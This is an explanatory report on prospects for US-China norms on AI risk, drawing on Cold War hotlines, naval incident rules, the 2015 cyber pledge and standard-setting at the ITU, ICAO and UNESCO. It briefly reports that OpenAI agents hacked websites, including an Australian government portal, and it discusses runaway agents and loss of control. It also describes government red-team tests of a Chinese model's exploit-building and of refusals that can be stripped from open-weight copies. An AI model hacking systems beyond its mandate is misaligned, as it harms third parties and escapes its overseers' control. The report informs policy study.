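# Can the United States and China agree norms on AI risk, and why can UN agencies set few of the standards?

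## Norms, standards and dialogues: what each can do

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so a rule on its dangers would miss much of the technology if either country ignored it. Officials from both governments first met to discuss those dangers in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue and a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. Over the same period the United Nations set up its own debates and an expert panel on AI. The UN's specialised agencies are international organisations, each with its own treaty, members and budget. These agencies, especially the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which handles telecommunications and digital technology, continued to write technical documents about AI.

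In news reports, an "agreement on AI" can mean a treaty, a line in one government's press release, or something a minister told a television interviewer. These differ a good deal in what they oblige anyone to do.

### A testing rule in four forms

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which they cite and mostly follow, whether or not it is legally binding. One possible norm is that companies should test powerful AI models before release to find out whether they would help someone break into a power grid or grow a dangerous virus. This would be a norm between Washington and Beijing if laboratories in both countries routinely ran such tests and each government complained when a company on the other side skipped them. If the other government responded by making an excuse for the lapse, that would suggest it accepted the rule, even without a signed agreement.

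A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A treaty on testing might require each state to stop companies from releasing models above a certain size until an approved laboratory had examined them. Each state would then have to change its own laws to match, and the other could treat a failure to comply as a breach of international law. But two thirds of the senators present must consent before an American president can ratify a treaty, and neither government is likely to accept one without verification, meaning a way to check that the other is complying. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described an arms control treaty for AI as very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

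A political declaration is a text that governments sign or endorse without taking on a legal duty. In the testing example, the two leaders would state that they intend their companies to test powerful models before release. A government that later lost interest would break no law, but critics could quote the declaration against it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a declaration on another AI subject, in which the United States and nine partners promised in November 2026 to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China was not among them, and its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The declaration may help to form a norm among the ten signatories, but it does little to help form one with China.

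A technical standard is a published specification for building, testing or describing a product or process, and it is normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A standard for testing AI models before release would specify the details that a treaty or declaration leaves out: which tasks the model must attempt, whether its safeguards are on or off, and what score counts as dangerous.

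These details can change the result. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre inside the US Commerce Department, examined a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. One hacking test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The centre gave each model a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then measured how powerful an attack the model could build. For these tests, its staff switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure the most the models could do, but left it on for separate tests of what the models refuse. They ran Z.ai's model on their own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. In mathematics, scores fell by 5 to 10% when they left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A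 Chinese laboratory could, in good faith, choose differently on each of these points and report a different result for the same model.

If two governments agreed on testing but not on a method, each could pass its own companies by whatever test suited it. If they agreed on a method but nobody expected companies to use it, companies could ignore it. National law can require its use, but countries differ on how much they want to require. According to Tony Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and testing tools without a general AI statute, while Brazil has a draft law that sorts AI uses by risk. The same test method might therefore be optional in Singapore and compulsory in Brazil. ITU Recommendations are technical standards that no state has to apply, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is not binding either.

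Treaties, declarations and standards are documents, whereas a norm consists of what states expect and do. Governments can sign a declaration that never becomes a norm because nobody acts on it, or follow a practice for years before anyone writes it down.

### What a dialogue is for

A dialogue is a procedure in which officials meet on some schedule with some agenda. It may produce any of these documents, or only a date for the next meeting. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's first notice of the September agreement, described a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". That wording does not commit either side to test a model. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he expected the two sides to exchange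 best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could grow into a common method, which companies might in time be expected to use, but it could just as well go no further. Trump had expressed reluctance in September about adding new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

After a closed meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, which diplomats call a readout. A readout is written evidence of what one side wants on the record. The September readouts were close in substance but differed over the dialogue's name. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Ben Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's 2026 term for AI in general, not for AI beyond human ability. The White House said the leaders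 had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese foreign ministry referred to a "China-US AI Dialogue". Some claims do not appear in any readout. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Dialogues between rivals often aim at confidence-building measures, which are steps such as a hotline or advance notice that lower the risk of one side misreading the other without limiting what either may build. In the testing example, one government might warn the other before a laboratory ran a large hacking test, so that stray traffic was not mistaken for an attack. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is another such measure. It was not yet working in mid-November, when VOA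 relayed a Reuters report that the two sides still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Experts and former officials also meet in unofficial dialogues, known as track two, without authority to commit their governments. Participants could draft a testing method or a definition of an "incident" with little political risk, but the draft would have no standing until officials took it up.

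### Which risks the talks cover

Officials use "AI risk" for several dangers, and a measure that helps with one may do little for another. Misuse, such as getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, is probably the easiest to test for. Governments already test foreign models for it. In July 2026 the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI separately found that another model, GLM-5.2, refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused on ten tasks that required it to build a working exploit. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the result shows how readily the model answers, not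 how useful its answers would be to someone making a weapon.

GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run a private copy. Users can remove the refusals from such a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for those a company keeps on its own servers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a rule on testing before release could burden Chinese developers more, even if its wording were identical for both countries.

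Accidents and loss of control are a separate concern, in which the system does harm that nobody asked for. In 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The third concern is military escalation, because commanders might rely on faulty machine advice or mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times cited the researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying that if runaway agents entered sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The same article named mass surveillance as another possible flashpoint.

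The two governments rank these items differently. Washington gives great weight to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to extract capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation. The American concern is closer to a complaint about theft than to a warning of shared danger, so it seems an unlikely basis for agreement. American officials also stress attacks on infrastructure and biological threats, where agreement is easier to imagine. Chinese officials warn more broadly of threats to security and governance, and in public their foreign ministry puts access first, insisting that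 AI should benefit all humanity.

### Who speaks for each side

On the American side, the White House sets policy and the Treasury leads the talks. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng co-chaired the September round, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The State Department handles declarations with partner countries. The Commerce Department has two jobs that are awkward to combine. It houses CAISI, which would know most about a common testing method, and it writes the export controls that restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

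The United States is still studying part of its position. Trump has created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and given it 120 days to report. Its subjects include standards for advanced models, and its charter reportedly proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

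China's foreign ministry issues the public statements on leaders' meetings, while its Commerce Ministry speaks for the trade talks that have included the new AI dialogue. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the September round the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Geneva talks, more than two years earlier, took place outside that mechanism. Including AI in the trade talks gives it a channel that already works and has the leaders' attention, but may also make the AI dialogue depend on how the tariff negotiations are going.

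Other Chinese bodies would have to carry out much of what the negotiators agreed. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry and many of its standards, and the Cyberspace Administration regulates online services. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. China already has a form of compulsory checking, but much of it concerns content that the state forbids. A model could pass without being tested for the hacking and biological abilities that interest CAISI.

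### How far apart the two countries are

In late 2026 American companies lead Chinese ones by roughly half a year on the broader measures. The research institute Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In late November the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the best public American model scored 65 points on another index and the best Chinese one 47. That index had recently changed its method, partly to China's disadvantage. The article estimated that the lag could reach nine months.

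Some figures from the same year suggest that the two countries are almost level. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7% between the top models. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the LiveBench test, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, although only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a harder task, rewriting software in a different programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model about six months older, but in hacking it matched one only about four months older.

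The size of the US lead in AI affects how freely Washington will talk. Chan thought that Trump's confidence in being ahead gave him more room to approve discussions with Beijing. But when Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before slowing AI development how much would be enough, none of them had a clear answer.

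## What rival powers agreed before AI: hotlines, naval rules and the 2015 cyber pledge

The United States has made small agreements with its rivals since the early 1960s, usually when larger ones were out of reach. Four are relevant to AI. Three are confidence-building measures: a hotline with Moscow, rules for Soviet and American warships, and channels between the American and Chinese militaries. The fourth is a 2015 pledge by the United States and China to refrain from cyber theft, which the United States said was profitable for China. Compliance with this pledge is the hardest to judge.

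### The Washington-Moscow hotline

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to negotiate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. Khrushchev had one reply broadcast on Radio Moscow because that was faster. The United States proposed a direct line in December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and their representatives at a disarmament committee in Geneva signed a memorandum on 20 June. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes the memorandum as the two countries' first bilateral arms control agreement, although it limited no weapons. Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a "limited but practical step" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

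The hotline agreement imposed only slight written duties. Each government had to keep its own end of the teletype link working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. The link was for emergencies, but the American proposal had advised against listing in advance which situations would count. Both sides also expected leaders to use the link privately and to calm a crisis, mostly through an unwritten understanding.

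Nobody sent a substantive message over the hotline until 5 June 1967, the first morning of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked President Lyndon Johnson to restrain Israel. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the two men had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June. Time stamps in the department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that one evening a message left the Moscow terminal at 6:07, Washington time, and arrived three minutes later. Johnson had it by 6:15. His answer went out at 8:23, after he had met his advisers and hesitated over what to offer. The hotline had removed most of the delay in transmission, but a president still needed time to decide how to respond.

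Washington also used the line that week to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, which was close to the designers' intent. But on 10 June Kosygin threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast in response. Miller judges that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point. The crisis passed partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop, so the ceasefire is weak evidence that the hotline works.

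Later leaders strayed further from the hotline's original purpose. Henry Kissinger recalled sending a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. Simon and Simon, in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, studied the six times President Jimmy Carter used the line to contact Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and found that he broke at least one accepted rule of use every time. In March 1977 he wrote about arms negotiations, which were not an emergency. Brezhnev replied through ordinary diplomatic channels, and Soviet officials privately asked Carter not to do it again.

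Carter's sharpest use of the hotline came in December 1979, when he demanded that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. UPI (1979) reported the exchange almost immediately, and Carter later attacked Brezhnev's answer on television. The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from Minutes No 177 of the CC CPSU Politburo meeting* (1979) shows that the Soviet leadership had approved that answer, which rejected Carter's account of the invasion. A year later Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to use the hotline to warn Moscow to stay out of Poland. He treated the 1977 breach as a precedent, arguing that the White House had already used the hotline outside a crisis.

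The two governments nevertheless kept to their written agreement. The link has run since August 1963, and they added satellites, then facsimile machines, then email. Ordinary diplomatic communications were as fast by the late 1960s, so speed does not explain why the link survived. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) argues that the line helps leaders believe each other, because choosing it signals that they will set suspicion aside for the length of the crisis. For this to work, both leaders must see the situation as a crisis and the messages must stay private, which would explain why Carter got so little from the hotline. However, the paper tests the idea on the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, which were chosen because they had ended in cooperation, so it cannot show how often the trust fails to appear.

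### Rules for warships

By the mid-1960s the Soviet navy had grown from a coastal force into a worldwide one, and its ships began operating wherever American ships did. Aircraft flew low over the other side's vessels, and captains steered at each other to see who would turn first. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, lists two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971. The United States had suggested talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1970. Naval staff then negotiated an agreement on incidents at sea in two nine-day sessions, and the two navies' chiefs signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

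The Incidents at Sea Agreement lists things that a captain or pilot must do or refrain from doing. FAS summarises the main ones:

- Ships watching the other side's vessels must keep a safe distance and use accepted international signals when manoeuvring nearby.
- Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at the bridge.
- Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
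- Each side gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. The negotiators did not try to limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. At American insistence, they also wrote no rules for submarines operating against each other, perhaps the most dangerous and most secret activity of all.

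Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and officers met once a year to review them. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how this nearly broke down in 1980, just after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In April an American landing ship, the Harlan County, was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted six violations in eight days, then two more. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that postponement would let Moscow accuse Washington of breaching the agreement, and added that the review existed precisely so that the Americans could complain about violations. The delegation went but skipped the lavish social programme. Their Soviet hosts, somewhat hurt, repeatedly said that the Soviet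 Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The rules may have changed what crews did. Pedrozo (2012) writes that two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. He was arguing against a similar agreement with China, so he had little reason to exaggerate this one's success. But the count depends on what captains chose to report, and détente may explain some of the drop, because both governments wanted fewer quarrels of any kind in the early 1970s.

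The 1980s are a better test, since relations were then very poor. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and the Soviet Navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet, quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), remembered the American protest as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and the Soviets stopped. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said that same year that when a type of harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the annual meeting and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Nearly all of this testimony comes from American naval men who were proud of the agreement, but it describes particular practices that ended after particular complaints,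 which détente cannot explain.

One gap in the agreement's record, according to Pedrozo, came in 1988, when Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement covered only the high seas, and the officers who wrote its rules had left disputes over territorial waters for others to settle.

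### The American and Chinese militaries

Washington and Beijing agreed to a leaders' hotline in 1998, about 27 years after American officials first considered one. That year they also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American negotiators kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because of their Cold War associations. The text still borrowed many provisions from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, including yearly consultations whose details both sides keep private, but it left out the special signals that Soviet and American ships had used.

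Three years later, in April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. In March 2009, five Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable, about 75 miles off Hainan. One passed within 100 yards of it, as Fox News' *Team Obama should take the Reagan approach to rising tensions* recounts.

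The two militaries added a defence telephone link in 2008 and, in 2014, memoranda on advance notice and on behaviour at sea. One memorandum provides for a yearly assessment of incidents, but Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes the understandings as ambiguous and voluntary, and the two sides interpret basic terms in the law of the sea differently. The agreements also left the main dispute unsettled, because Beijing objects to American surveillance near its coast however safely the crews behave. Chinese officials have long suspected that rules for safer encounters would mainly make the surveillance easier to continue. Soviet and American captains, by contrast, trailed each other all over the world, so both sides stood to gain about equally from such rules.

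The hotlines have worked no better. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later confirmed the refusal, saying the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, had complained that the few times Americans had used the hotlines, the phone rang for hours in an empty room.

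An empty room suggests that no one at the Chinese end had authority to answer, which better staffing might fix. Wei's refusal in 2023 was a protest, which better equipment would not have prevented. Beijing had protested in a similar way in August 2022, when it cancelled the maritime consultations and two other sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The maritime group did not meet again until April 2024, after the two presidents had agreed to restore military contacts. In 1980 the Americans had considered cancelling a similar meeting with Moscow in protest, but decided that they needed it.

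The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The count is from the American side only, and Beijing blames the American flights. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, found it unclear how well the existing arrangements would cope as states send more ships to follow each other closely. It is hard to point to a practice that the American or Chinese military stopped because officers complained about it at a yearly meeting.

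### The 2015 cyber pledge

For years American companies had accused Chinese hackers of stealing designs, price lists and negotiating plans. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for such theft, and in the summer of 2015 the Obama administration signalled that it might impose sanctions. On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. Both governments published the commitment, which was a political declaration rather than a treaty.

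The pledge's wording is narrow. If a Chinese agency stole the plans of an American aircraft engine, the theft would breach the pledge if the agency gave them to a state-owned manufacturer to help it win orders, but not if it gave them to air force engineers who wanted to know how American jets perform. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, including the theft of millions of US government personnel records that Washington had discovered in 2015. Leaving out ordinary spying made agreement possible, because neither country would have promised to stop it. The narrow wording also meant that proving a breach required evidence of what the thief intended and who received the files, as well as of the theft itself.

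The presidents also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which met three times before Obama left office. It included a hotline, which Miller lists as starting in 2016.

The best-known evidence on compliance is a count that FireEye, an American security company, published in June 2016. Its analysts examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups they believed were based in China, and plotted how many were active each month. The number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents announced the pledge, and most of it had happened by then.

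The fall in detected intrusions has several possible explanations. American pressure before the summit, above all the indictments, fits the timing better than the pledge does. So do Xi's campaign against corruption in the armed forces, which would have discouraged officers from hacking on the side for business clients, and his reorganisation of the military, which brought its cyber units together at the end of 2015. Most worryingly, the hackers may have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and its analysts thought the remaining groups were working more selectively and still getting in. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported within weeks of the summit that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement.

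By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge. The US Trade Representative reported in March that the commercial theft had continued, and in November a senior National Security Agency official said that China had gone well beyond the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a hacking campaign that had run for more than a decade, alleging that they worked with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Beijing denied the charges. The alleged link to the ministry lends some weight to the idea that part of the hacking had moved from soldiers to civilians who were harder to detect. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the pledge strengthened a decline in the theft for a year or two, and that the decline had other causes.

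### What the lasting agreements had in common, and where AI differs

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record of the four. It covered a short list of manoeuvres, and the victim of a breach usually saw it happen and could photograph it. Sailors discussed breaches the following year, and they knew what a dangerous approach looked like and would meet each other at sea again. The cyber pledge was also narrow, but a company might discover a theft months later and never learn who had benefited. Ministers ran the pledge's dialogue, which depended on the administration that had set it up.

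These features were not enough for the American and Chinese militaries. They had visible incidents and, in most years, a forum where officers could discuss them, but they lacked a shared wish to make the encounters routine. The hotline survived repeated misuse, probably because it cost little and neither side could gain anything by cutting it off. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest asking of any AI proposal who would notice a breach and whether both sides want to solve the problem.

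Some AI risks resemble a collision at sea. If a runaway American agent got into a Chinese network, Washington would need to explain quickly, and the incident channel of September 2026 is meant for such a case. A government could also promise advance notice of large hacking tests, similar to the three to five days' notice that the navies gave each other, without revealing what the model can do.

The resemblance is weaker in what the other side can observe. A destroyer flies a flag, and its captain answers to an admiral. Software leaves traces in the network it enters, but investigators may need weeks to work out where it came from. If it ran on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, the developer may know nothing about it. A promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release would be even harder to check, because a laboratory that skipped the test would look the same from outside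 as one that had run it. In this respect, a rule on testing is closer to the cyber pledge than to the naval rules.

Another difference is that private companies build AI models. The US Navy could order its pilots to approach Soviet bombers differently, but the White House would have to persuade OpenAI to change its practices or find a law that compelled it to. Beijing has more direct powers over its companies, but it too would depend on their engineers to explain what went wrong in an accident. Those engineers are the nearest equivalent to the naval officers at the annual reviews. The officers mostly discussed manoeuvres that both crews had watched, whereas the engineers would be talking to competitors, and an honest account of an accident might reveal how a model works.

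A yearly meeting may also be too slow for AI, because companies replace their leading models within months. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Moscow and Washington agreed to set up in 1987, are a more suitable arrangement. Their staff are on duty day and night and pass on both routine and urgent notifications. Miller also describes a phone line that Russian and American officers used to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. Press reports said they used it as often as ten or twelve times a day, and people who call that often know who will answer.

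## How UN agencies make standards, and where their authority ends

Two governments agreed the hotline and the naval rules, and could keep to them without anyone else's help. UN specialised agencies serve nearly every state, and American and Chinese delegates already meet at them even when relations are bad. Both governments took part in the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) radio conference in Dubai in late 2023, before their militaries had resumed maritime talks. The ITU therefore seems a ready place to write common AI standards, but its members have kept tight control over what it may do.

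### How the ITU approves a standard

The ITU, founded in 1865, has 193 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations (ITU, 2024). Under the ITU Constitution, each state has one vote at the main conferences and in the technical committees, so the United States and China each have the same voting power as Fiji. Companies join the radio, standards or development sector as "Sector Members". They can chair meetings, propose texts and take part in adopting Recommendations, but they have no vote.

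All member states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets policy and elects the secretary-general. A separate assembly, also held every four years, governs the standards sector. Most of the drafting happens between assemblies in study groups, which are committees of engineers and officials with assigned topics.

Suppose a Korean phone company and a Chinese equipment maker want a common format for marking AI-generated video. They would submit a draft to a study group, whose members would debate and revise it until they judged it mature. Under the ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), texts with policy or regulatory implications then normally go through a slow procedure in which the ITU formally consults governments, while purely technical texts take a faster route. Texts approved by either route become Recommendations with the same status.

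The ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) sets out the fast procedure. Once the study group consents, the ITU posts the draft and gives members four weeks to comment. If nobody raises anything beyond spelling mistakes, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If a state or a company objects, experts revise the text, and members usually get three more weeks to review it. Any remaining objections go to a study group meeting, which tries to reach unanimous agreement. If that fails, the text still passes unless two or more of the states present oppose it. The current edition of these rules, dated January 2024 (ITU 2024), left the procedure unchanged.

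The ITU approves most of its standards through a fast procedure introduced in 2001. According to the ITU's *Standards approval*, an average text took about four years to approve and publish until the mid-1990s, and the fast procedure cut that to about two months, excluding drafting.

On the slow route, the ITU announces the plan to approve a text at least three months before the meeting and asks every member state whether the study group may consider it. At least 70% of the replies must be favourable, so if only 20 governments answer, 14 are enough. At the meeting, any state present can stop the study group from approving the text by formally opposing it. A state that does not support the text can instead abstain or accept it with a recorded reservation, which lets the approval go ahead.

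A single government cannot block a text on the fast route, but any government at the approval meeting can stop the fast approval by declaring that the text has policy or regulatory implications, or that this is in doubt. If the text then moves to the slow route, the same government can block it alone. Members can take a deadlocked text to the assembly, which meets every four years, but that could mean a long wait. The video format might pass as a technical matter. But a standard defining when an AI model is too dangerous to release would plainly have policy implications, so either Washington or Beijing could hold it up.

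### Why states accept binding rules on radio

Unlike a Recommendation, the Radio Regulations are a treaty. They divide the radio spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, mobile phones, satellites and air navigation. Thirty states signed the first version in Berlin in 1906, mainly to settle how ships and shore stations should communicate. According to ITU, the Regulations now fill more than 2,000 pages and cover more than 40 kinds of radio service. Governments renegotiate parts of them every three or four years, and the latest revision took effect in January 2025.

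A country that wants to launch a communications satellite notifies the ITU of the orbital position and frequencies it plans to use, then negotiates with any state whose registered satellites might suffer interference. *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements* (Jakhu, c. 2010) calls the system "first-come, first-served" because a registered satellite has protection against later ones, and its owner has no legal duty to make room for them.

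The ITU cannot impose sanctions on a state that breaks these rules. Governments are supposed to settle complaints with each other. They can ask the ITU's radio bureau for help, but the bureau and the Radio Regulations Board, a part-time panel of elected experts, can only recommend a solution. An unresolved case goes to the next world conference, where, in Jakhu's view, wider politics tends to decide it. The treaties also provide for arbitration, and 64 states had signed a protocol making it compulsory among themselves, but nobody had used either. Under the ITU Constitution, states also keep "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, although these should avoid harmful interference as far as possible.

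Governments still follow most of the rules, mainly out of self-interest. Two transmitters using the same frequency within range of each other spoil both signals, so a state that ignored the allocations would disrupt its neighbours' broadcasts and also harm its own airliners and phone users. Its satellites would have no claim to protection from interference. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* credits this long-term self-interest with keeping harmful interference down, since the ITU could enforce its rules only by asking states to cooperate.

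The system works less well when the interference doesn't hurt those causing it. Jakhu describes a European Space Agency satellite, built for 315 million euros to measure soil moisture and ocean salinity, which picked up radar, television and radio transmissions in a band reserved for passive listening. The interference did not harm the people running the transmitters, and the agency had to begin the slow process of getting the transmissions shut down. Deliberate jamming is even harder to stop. In 2010 the Board urged Iran to stop blocking foreign Persian-language broadcasts carried by European satellites, but the jamming continued because Iran intended the interference.

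Most AI risks look more like these exceptions. A laboratory that skips a safety test saves money and reaches the market sooner, while any harm may fall on a power company in another country. Runaway agents are perhaps the risk most like ordinary radio interference, because a developer that cannot control its agents may find them in its own systems first. Both governments therefore have some reason to want containment rules, even if nobody enforces them.

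### Aviation, ethics and the committees outside the UN

Aviation has a useful middle course between a binding treaty and a non-binding Recommendation. The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency. Under Article 37, member states promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO's governing council adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard it finds impracticable, but the state must notify ICAO of the difference at once. If ICAO has amended a standard and a state does not plan to change its own rules to match, the state has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then tells the other members.

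A government that departs from an ICAO aviation standard is supposed to declare it, whereas one that ignores an ITU Recommendation need not tell anyone. Some states file late or not at all, but the system still has some force because international flights have to land in other countries. A state can refuse to recognise another's aircraft and pilot certificates if they fall below ICAO's minimum standards, and since the early 1990s the United States has barred airlines from adding American routes when their home regulator falls short of those standards.

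Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, list ICAO among seven mechanisms that might serve as models for accountability in AI. Under an AI equivalent of Article 38, Washington and Beijing would endorse a common way of testing models, and each would publish the points on which its own rules differed. Both would keep control of their laws and learn from what the other published. But an interagency white paper from the United Nations (2024) warned that AI is decentralised, unlike aviation, shipping or nuclear energy. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but nobody has to approve an open-weight model before people use it.

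In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It covers AI systems from research to disassembly and recommends, among many other things, that governments not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted it, although Chinese authorities run one of the world's largest camera networks. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

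A UNESCO recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires governments to put it before the competent national authorities, normally within a year, and later to report on what they have done about it. A government can do both without following the recommendation's principles. UNESCO also developed a readiness assessment, in which a country answers questions about its laws, schools, research, economy and digital infrastructure and receives a report on the gaps. The assessment can help a ministry that has never dealt with AI, but it covers a country's institutions and does not test whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon.

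The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would leave again. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, because UNESCO's constitution delays a departure until the end of the year after notice is given. The United States will then have no vote in UNESCO's General Conference, pay no dues and have no duty to report on the AI recommendation. American companies' legal duties will not change, because the recommendation never imposed any on them. The United States will no longer take part when members revise or interpret the recommendation, though China still will.

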